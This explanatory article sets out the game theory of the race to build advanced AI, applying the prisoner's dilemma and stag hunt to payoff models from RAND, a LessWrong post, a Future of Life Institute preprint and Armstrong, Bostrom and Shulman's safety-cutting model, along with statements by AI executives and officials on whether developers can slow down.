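# Collective-action dilemmas and the race to build advanced AI

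## The claim that AI developers are forced to race

In a collective-action dilemma, each member of a group does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had held back together. Economists and political scientists have used the idea to explain price wars, arms races and the overuse of shared resources such as fishing grounds (the tragedy of the commons). In recent years, people in AI companies and governments have applied it to AI. A small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then superintelligence, which would do that work far better. Many of the people involved say that the work is dangerous and that they would like more time to make it safe, but that they cannot take that time because their rivals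 would not.

In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible, at the expense of safety work if necessary. Restraint is any deliberate choice to develop AI more slowly or more safely than a racing developer would. It includes pausing, which means temporarily stopping capability development, and pacing, which means letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety work allows.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about states in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in a tight race, democracies and their authoritarian competitors would each be "forced to throw any caution by the wayside, fearing the other getting superintelligence first". He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear the risks would also see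 that falling a few months behind might put it behind permanently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said something similar at a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January 2026. He expected AI to outdo people at everything in perhaps one to two years, and told Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head, that he would much prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten. When the moderator remarked that Amodei could just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce.

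The claim has three parts, and evidence can test each of them:

1. Each developer gains by racing, whatever the others do.
2. All of them would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.
3. Nobody can change the game, whether by law, by agreement or by better ways of checking what rivals are doing.

The conclusion that racing is unavoidable depends on all of these propositions. If the first is false, a developer who expects the others to hold back may have good reason to hold back too. If the second is false, there is no dilemma, because the developers are getting the outcome they want. If only the third is false, the argument becomes a case for changing the rules.

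People who make the claim don't always hold all three propositions. Aschenbrenner thought that the United States would have no room for caution with a two-month lead, but that with a lead of about two years it could use some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. So on his account the pressure to race depends on how close the rival is. He also expected China to accept a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, so he thought the game could change, though only after one side had nearly won.

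### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Take two bakeries on the same street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. With both shut on Sundays, each earns 1,000 a week. Sunday wages cost 150. Nobody eats more bread because the shops are open an extra day, so a bakery that opens alone gains only what it takes from its neighbour, which is 350 a week. If both open, no customers switch and each bakery simply pays the extra wages. Bakery A's earnings come first in each cell:

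| | B stays shut | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays shut** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 650 / 1,200 |
| **A opens** | 1,200 / 650 | 850 / 850 |

If B stays shut, A earns 1,200 by opening and 1,000 by staying shut. If B opens, A earns 850 by opening and 650 by staying shut. Opening is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same numbers, so both open and earn 850 each, although each would have earned 1,000 if both had stayed shut.

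That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A bakery that went back to closing on Sundays while the other stayed open would earn 650 instead of 850. Both staying shut is not an equilibrium, because either bakery could raise its earnings from 1,000 to 1,200 by opening.

The sums of money stand for payoffs, and a payoff is the value a player puts on an outcome after counting all its drawbacks and risks. A baker who values her free Sundays has to include them in her payoffs, and a developer who thinks its own system might cause a catastrophe has to include that risk. It makes no sense to establish on commercial grounds that racing is dominant and then weigh the danger separately, because the danger may determine whether racing is dominant.

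Game theorists give the four payoffs standard names. Staying shut corresponds to cooperating, or restraint, and opening corresponds to defecting, or racing. T is the temptation payoff, for defecting while the other cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects. The order in which a player ranks these four determines the kind of game, and fairly small changes to the bakeries' circumstances are enough to move them from one kind to another:

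| Game | Ordering | What changes for the bakeries | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Nothing | 1,200, 1,000, 850, 650 | Both open |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Neighbours resent a lone Sunday opener, which costs it 250 in trade | 950, 1,000, 850, 650 | Both shut, or both open |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Sunday visitors bring each open shop an extra 250 | 1,450, 1,000, 1,100, 650 | Both open |
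| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Sunday wages rise from 150 to 500 | 850, 1,000, 500, 650 | Both shut |

The first proposition means that T > R and P > S, and the second that R > P. Together they give the ordering of the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, which is why people who say they have no choice but to race so often cite that game. The third proposition, which is separate from this ordering, is the assumption that the payoffs are fixed and the players cannot bind themselves before they choose.

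The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if every one of them keeps to his post. The first proposition fails in this game, because a player who is sure of the other's restraint does best by showing restraint too. But players may still fail to show restraint if they don't trust each other enough. With the numbers in the table, a baker who thinks her neighbour will stay shut with probability *p* expects 1,000*p* + 650(1 − *p*) from staying shut and 950*p* + 850(1 − *p*) from opening, so staying shut is better only if *p* is above 0.8. If she is only 70% confident in him, she will open, even though she would lose money by doing so if he stayed shut. Writers on AI also call this game an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

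In deadlock each player does better when both race than when both hold back, so there is nothing to rescue. In harmony restraint is best whatever the other does, and nobody needs a treaty. (If T > R but S > P, the game is chicken: each player wants to race only if the other does not.)

A passer-by who saw both bakeries open on a Sunday could not tell whether the owners were in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt without enough trust. Similarly, AI developers could be racing in any of these games, and the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, reliable information about the rival could be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not help by itself, because a player who knew for certain that the other would hold back would still race. Someone would have to change the payoffs, or the players would have to meet repeatedly and respond to each other's conduct.

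### From RAND to arms races

The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND research institute, wanted to see whether real people would settle on the equilibrium that Nash had just defined. They had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, and the two cooperated 60 times, far more than the theory of the single game would suggest. Later that year Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser at Princeton, needed an example for a talk to psychologists and made up the story that gave the game its name. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

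Strategists soon applied this kind of reasoning to weapons, treating arming as defection and disarming as cooperation. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if each state most wants to be the only one armed, most fears being the only one unarmed, and would rather see both disarmed than both armed. Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and conflict in 1960 and Glenn Snyder's comparison of the prisoner's dilemma with chicken in 1971 made such games part of the study of international politics. In 1978, Robert Jervis tied them to the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. He argued that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The prisoner's dilemma was never the only model in the field, and Jervis also took the stag hunt seriously as a model of relations between states.

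Aschenbrenner drew on this history for what is probably his best argument against a treaty. He wrote that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret crash programme to build more would not have let either overpower the other. In the terms used above, T was not very tempting. He thought AI would be different because a lead of only months could be decisive, and a party that cheated could gain it before anyone reacted. His conclusion follows from his premise, but the premise is an estimate of how much a few months' lead would be worth in a technology that did not exist.

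### Companies and states

The word "race" covers two contests. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. A government could bind all the companies in its country, much as a Sunday trading law would bind both bakeries. States compete for military and political power with no authority above them. A treaty between them survives only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it, or can detect a breach and respond. So the third proposition, that nobody can change the game, is much harder to defend for companies than for states.

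Amodei made roughly this distinction in Davos. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest that mattered would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". By September he had a plan, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities and sorted the measures by who has to take part. Anthropic could give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, and he committed the company to doing so. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would take an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Coordination with authoritarian governments would fall to other governments.

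The unilateral step of letting evaluators in is weak evidence against the first proposition, because it slows a company only a little. It mainly lets others check whether the company keeps its promises, which is what players in a stag hunt need.

The second step runs into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* (2026), Amodei and other executives have asked the US government for an exemption so that they can coordinate on safety. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's light-touch approach to AI regulation, answered that the companies should go ahead and slow down, and should stop pretending that they need anyone's permission. He is right that any company can slow down alone, just as either bakery can stay shut alone for 650 a week. But the executives want to slow down together, and antitrust law is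 a real obstacle to that. Sacks's stronger objection is that the companies could be liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack, so their wish to slow down may not be selfless. If he is right about liability, it already lowers the payoff from racing, and a company gives up less by slowing down than the simple story suggests.

The race between companies and the race between states also affect each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, though its own model assumes that governments steer the whole effort. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) notes that Amodei himself accepts that the United States' lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. A company can therefore cite the race between states as its reason for not settling the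 race between companies. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the lead and how much of it the restraint would use up. According to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate* (2026), Amodei called the race between states the hardest dilemma of all because an agreement would need very strict verification, which might take years to build.

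### What a model can establish

In a game-theoretic model, racing is a player's best choice if it chooses once, cannot make a binding agreement, and ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: racing while the other holds back, both holding back, both racing, and holding back while the other races. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, whatever the facts about AI. Whether any real company or government ranks the outcomes this way is a factual question that cannot be settled by mathematics alone.

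Even the assumption that the players want the same prize needs support. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 New York Times podcast episode, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found it hard to call the contest between the United States and China a race, because American developers put AGI and superintelligence first while China concentrates on practical applications and wide deployment. If Chan is right, a table that gives both sides the same payoffs is wrong about at least one of them.

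Officials mostly assert the payoffs of the race without justifying them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, and President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) treats such remarks as claims that the winner's advantage is as large as possible. This is a sensible reading, and it means the officials are assuming that there will be a single winner, the lead will last, and a catastrophe would not ruin the winner along with everyone else.

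The second proposition is that everyone would prefer mutual restraint. The evidence for this from company heads is mostly their own statements. Hassabis said in Davos that a slightly slower pace might be good, but that it "would require some coordination". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call in September. These statements fit a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. They are also weak evidence, since an executive who asks for joint restraint gives up nothing until the others accept.

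Trump's remarks suggest otherwise. When he was asked the day after Amodei's essay appeared whether the industry should slow down, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. AP also reported his view that winning would itself help deal with the risks. He may have meant only that America should not slow down alone. But if he would rather have both countries race than have both hold back, the game is deadlock for the American side, and no assurance from Beijing would make restraint attractive.

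## When two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma and when they do not

A government that says it has no choice but to race is claiming that T exceeds R, meaning it would gain by racing even if its rival held back. Whether it would gain depends on how much better it is to finish first than second, how much racing improves its chance of finishing first, and how much danger racing adds. Abraham and colleagues model these quantities in a game small enough to solve by hand.

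### The RAND model

Two countries choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing (the RAND report calls them "baseline" and "accelerated" development). Exactly one of them will develop AGI, whatever they choose. That country gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is normally smaller than A but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents all the danger that haste adds, including misuse of AGI to make weapons, loss of control over it, and war between great powers.

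| | Expected payoff | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: racing while the rival holds back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| R: both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| P: both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |
| S: holding back while the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |

This report illustrates RAND's formulas with its own values, A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

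Racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. So racing against a rival who holds back brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger, T > R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, R > T and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In the illustration, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. When c is 5, racing is dominant because a country gets 77 instead of 70 if its rival holds back, and 65 instead of 53 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 65, although each would have got 70 if both had held back. When c is 20, a country whose rival holds back gets 62 by racing and 70 by holding back, so racing is no longer dominant. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* therefore gives the condition under which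 the race would be a prisoner's dilemma but, despite its title, doesn't establish that the race is one.

The numbers also help clarify what people mean when they blame their rivals. With c at 5, a country races even if it is certain the other won't, so the other's conduct isn't what makes it race. Executives and officials who say they would gladly slow down if the other side did are describing the game with c at 20.

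Fairly small changes in x can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or the reverse. If haste barely helps, so that the slower country still wins 45% of the time, the gain from racing alone falls from 12 to 3, and a cost of 5 is enough for a stag hunt. If the slower country wins only 10% of the time, the gain is 24 and a cost of 20 is no longer enough. Raising B, the prize for coming second, from 40 to 90 would also shrink the original gain from 12 to 2.

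Because c is an expected cost, a small added chance of a very large loss can be enough. If each country counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000, ten times the payoff for coming first, c passes 12 once racing adds more than 1.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. But c includes only the danger that racing adds. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous, and would be just as dangerous if it came slowly, should set c at zero, in which case neither country gains from mutual restraint.

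In this model, mutual restraint always beats mutual racing by exactly c, the cost of racing, because two countries that race have the same even chance as two that hold back, but also bear that cost. This rules out deadlock, in which both countries would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. President Trump's remark that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead suggests a different situation, in which racing protects a lead that restraint might give away. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, and they list unequal payoffs among the factors that could change the result.

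### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag hunt, a country has good reason to hold back if its rival does, but no reason to hold back alone. If the rival races, both countries bear c whether or not the first country holds back, so c doesn't affect its choice. Holding back then only lowers its chance of coming first from 50% to 30%, which reduces its expected payoff by 12 whether c is 20 or 2,000. In this model, even a government terrified of the technology should race if it is sure its rival will.

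So each government has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Call that probability q. With c at 20, restraint brings 70q + 38(1 − q) and racing brings 62q + 50(1 − q). Restraint is ahead by 8 if the rival holds back and behind by 12 if it does not, so it pays only if q is above 0.6. For any stag hunt, the trust required is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

For the RAND payoffs, this reduces to (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 12/20 here. The RAND report doesn't give this formula, but it follows from the payoffs.

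Restraint can still be hard to achieve after c crosses the dividing line. If c is 13, just past the line, a government has to be 92% sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice, while at 60 it has to be only 20% sure. Abraham and colleagues describe mutual restraint in the stag hunt as just as stable as mutual racing. That is true for two countries that are already holding back and know it, but two that start out suspicious of each other will probably race unless c is well past the line.

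The result that racing is always the best reply to racing depends on the RAND model's debatable assumption that both countries bear all of c even if the careful one finishes first. One could argue instead that the danger comes from the system that wins, so a careful winner averts it. A lone racer, who wins 70% of the time, would then cause an expected harm of 0.7c, and two racers would cause c. A country that joined the race would add 0.3c to the expected harm. If c is more than 40, that outweighs the 12 it gains, and the country would hold back whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues mention the possibility that two racers create more danger than one but do not work it out.

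In the basic game, each country also chooses only once. In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, which makes restraint easier to sustain under some conditions.

### How likely disaster has to be

The RAND model uses one number for everything that could go wrong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, separates the chance of disaster from its size. It responds to people such as the commentator Hunter Ash, who hold that the winner takes all and that "there is no pause button".

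If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. If only one builds it, that country keeps control with probability 1 − p, in which case it gets W and the other gets −W. With probability p the builder loses control and both get D, a large negative number that stands for human extinction or something close to it. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and the first builder loses control with the same probability p.

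A country whose rival holds back therefore compares 0 with (1 − p)W − p|D|. The two are equal when

p = 1 / (1 + |D|/W).

Below that probability of doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash had suggested that an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%, but the threshold is that high only for someone who wants to win more than they fear extinction.

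The payoff for losing the race doesn't appear in the formula. T and R are both outcomes in which the country has not lost, so the fear of coming second, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, cannot by itself make the game a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts p at 12% has to be 81% sure, and one that puts p at 20% has to be 44% sure. If the second government also thought losing was three times as bad as winning was good, it would have to be 62% sure. (These figures apply the trust formula to the post's payoffs.) At the threshold itself the required trust is 100%, so the claim that an agreement becomes feasible there is correct only for two countries that fully trust each other.

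The threshold is 10% here, whereas about one percentage point of added danger was enough in the RAND illustration, mainly because restraint means different things in the two models. In the RAND model, somebody builds AGI anyway, and a country that races alone only improves its odds from 50% to 70%. In the LessWrong model, restraint means that nobody builds AGI, so a country that builds it anyway takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes. A country therefore has more to gain by cheating on an agreement to stop altogether than on an agreement to proceed carefully.

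The post's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building one. Under this assumption, only the winner's ability to control its system matters, and a country that joins the race adds no danger of its own. Ikaxas accepted in the comments that if the loser's system could also get out of control and cause doom, restraint could be the better choice whatever the rival did, over a range of high values of p. The RAND result changes for much the same reason when a second racer adds to the danger.

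The ratio of |D| to W is also open to dispute. A commenter objected that people may value winning as highly as they fear doom. Someone who cares about the very long run might see control of the far future as an enormous good, and an ageing leader might see fast progress as the only chance of not dying. If |D| equals W, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. Ikaxas replied that most people in government don't take life extension into account, though company heads might well. That seems right about governments, but it is a guess about motives, and we could not learn a given leader's ratio from research on AI safety.

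Unlike RAND's model, this one can produce deadlock, which happens if losing is less bad than winning is good and p is very low. For example, if winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and doom −9, both countries would rather race than stop as long as they put p below about 2.7%.

### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one rival to be ahead, whereas the RAND and LessWrong games treat the rivals as equals. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

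Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence, more slowly but with perfect safety. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. The outcome depends on the size of the lead and three other factors. The first is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (losing is worth nothing). The second is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. The third is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes a lead less decisive.

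Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony both states pause.
- In Preemption both race. This world contains the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases in which only one of the states would race against a paused rival.
- In Trust both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table below gives numerical results from the formulas in their appendix for a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

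| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 6 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion bears most directly on the claim that nobody can hold back alone. If the clear leader has a cost of 3 and pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. For a state that would otherwise almost certainly lose, that is worth a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The leader still wins 62% of the time. Racing too would restore its chance to 88%, but then whoever won would have raced, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from about 6% to 15%. The leader does better to accept the smaller chance of winning. So a state can have good selfish reasons to hold back while its rival races, even when the winner takes everything, although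 its restraint triples the less careful state's chance of winning.

The thresholds between the worlds aren't very high. For equal rivals, Preemption gives way to Trust once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8, and so does reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7. Rivals have less to gain by sprinting when neither is sure a sprint would succeed, or when second place is tolerable.

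These figures depend on an assumed risk of 15%, which Roussel and colleagues defend with surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. But those surveys covered advanced AI in general, whereas the model needs an estimate of how much more dangerous a racing developer would be than a careful one. With a risk of 5% instead of 15%, the line between Preemption and Trust for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also makes the generous assumption that those who pause are perfectly safe. A pause that removed only half of the danger would be worth less.

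### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

One can oppose racing for humanity's sake, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, took the bolder position that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defended that position from the premises of people who want to race. They granted that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. From these premises they derived three dangers.

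One danger of racing is war. If superintelligence would let its owner neutralise another country's nuclear weapons, a nuclear power that sees a rival close to building it has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways for a racing state to avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, which contradicts the premise that they are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race is close and the state cannot count on winning it.

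Another danger is loss of control. Only a very rapid jump in capability could give one state a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. Keeping control would be hardest during such a jump. A system strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.

Finally, racing could concentrate power at home. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also use it against their own country's courts and voters. This is a serious objection for citizens of a democracy, but it is less likely to deter governments, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to be the ones in charge.

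Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. The only reading of their example payoff table that fits their text gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. By the formula above, restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than 11% likely to hold back, so an agreement could work even with far from perfect verification. They also thought verification would be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are visible from outside and distinct from most civilian AI work.

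Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If it cares only about its survival, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it thinks China is 80% likely to hold back. Restraint would be the better choice only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

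Under the same theory, the required trust can thus be 11% or 90%, depending on how bad it is to lose to the rival. Katzke and Futerman wrote that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which is true if everything else stays the same. But the required trust also rises with P − S, the extra harm of being the only one to hold back, and this is the harm that advocates of racing have in mind. Two states also need to do more than show each other that they are rational, which Katzke and Futerman suggested was enough, because in a stag hunt a rational state races if it expects the other to race.

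Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, approached the stag hunt in steps. They began with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revised them three times:

| Consideration | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is very dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
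| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings large benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They pointed out that AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war, and that making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only some of them. Many of the other remedies are political and cannot be sped up much. They also argued that a small lead might not bring dominance, and that a rival could erase a lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centres it depends on.

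Only the last revision produces a stag hunt. Making mutual racing worse leaves T above R, so racing is still dominant. The next revision makes T and R equal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that racing was then no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. They could have made a stronger case from the danger alone, because a state that races by itself also creates danger, so T should fall along with P, as it does in the RAND model. Instead, their conclusion depends on the claim that cooperation would make mutual restraint much better than it first looked, and they did not try to estimate how likely governments are to achieve that cooperation. They also warned that only the order of the numbers matters, so the trust of one third required in the final row is not very meaningful.

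Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a country should do if its rival was certain to race. They thought such certainty unrealistic, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. A game with simultaneous choices leaves out this effect. In the RAND illustration with c at 20, suppose the rival will hold back with probability 0.7 if a country holds back, but only 0.5 if it races. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 60.4 and racing 56, although racing would be better if the probability were 0.5 whatever the country did. Restraint can influence the rival in this way only if the rival sees what the country is doing before committing itself.

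Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, added that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or planes. Two governments could therefore each believe that they would win a war, or that the other was about to pull ahead. They also argued that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that if it isn't, America would be starting the race it fears.

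### Payoffs as decision-makers see them

The best reply to these authors is that leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and they may think the danger is small. Katzke and Futerman's premises allow for this, because they cover how bad a loss of control would be for the state that suffered it, but not how likely it is. A leader can accept those premises, including that superintelligence would be decisive, and still think his own engineers would almost certainly keep control of it. If he puts the chance of doom at 2%, then by the threshold in the LessWrong post he is in a prisoner's dilemma unless he thinks doom is more than 49 times as bad as winning is good. He will act on that estimate and race even if it is wrong.

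One leader who sees little danger is enough to make both countries race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries estimate the danger equally, but acknowledge that real estimates may differ. Suppose that in the illustration one government puts c at 5 and the other at 20. The unworried government races whatever it expects its rival to do. The worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it knows that its rival won't, so it races too. Both will therefore hold back only if the less worried government's estimate of c is above the dividing line. Only evidence that racing is dangerous could change the unworried government's choice.

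Roussel and colleagues accept that leaders' perceptions are decisive, and they argue that leaders are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a statement on extinction risk signed that year by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so governments have not moved in only one direction. Under the models, leaders would also have to believe that racing adds enough danger to outweigh the advantage it gives, and neither the polls nor the declarations measure whether they do.

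## Cutting safety work to finish first

In the games described so far, each side either races or holds back. Real developers also choose how much testing to do before a release, how many researchers to put on safety, and how long to wait for their results. A developer can cut any of these to gain time, and its rivals can respond by cutting a little more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this process in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend theirs.

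### How much safety a lead can buy

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for every team. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their systems.

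A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. To win, the laggard has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be below s − lead. That is also its chance of success, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − lead. Overtaking pays only if

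s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of lead/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but don't show the steps.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. If e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader that chose a safety of 0.5 would lose to a laggard with a safety of just under 0.3, because a laggard that gets nothing from losing will accept a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard then has an expected payoff of 0.3 if it loses. It could win only by cutting its safety below 0.3, which would lower its expected payoff, so it has no reason to try. Once the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

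When two teams have equal capabilities, each can win by being very slightly less careful than the other, much as a shop can take all its neighbour's customers by charging a penny less. For any e above zero, both teams therefore take no precautions, and disaster is certain.

The name "enmity" is a little misleading. Armstrong and colleagues set success at 1 and disaster at 0 whatever they are actually worth, so e is the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster. In the LessWrong game, with winning worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, e would be 2/10, and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. A team can have a low e because it gets on with its rivals or because it is terrified of a disaster. Any e below 1 already makes a disaster worse than losing, though Roussel and colleagues present that possibility as an advance on this model.

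### Skill, numbers and information

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
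|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Less enmity or a greater importance of skill never makes the race more dangerous. If µ, the importance of skill, falls from 2 to 1, the figures in the first column rise to 50%, 67% and 67%. As µ approaches zero, teams stop taking precautions altogether.

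Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five in such a race lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. The chance falls because only teams with low capability take risks, and the most capable of five teams seldom has low capability.

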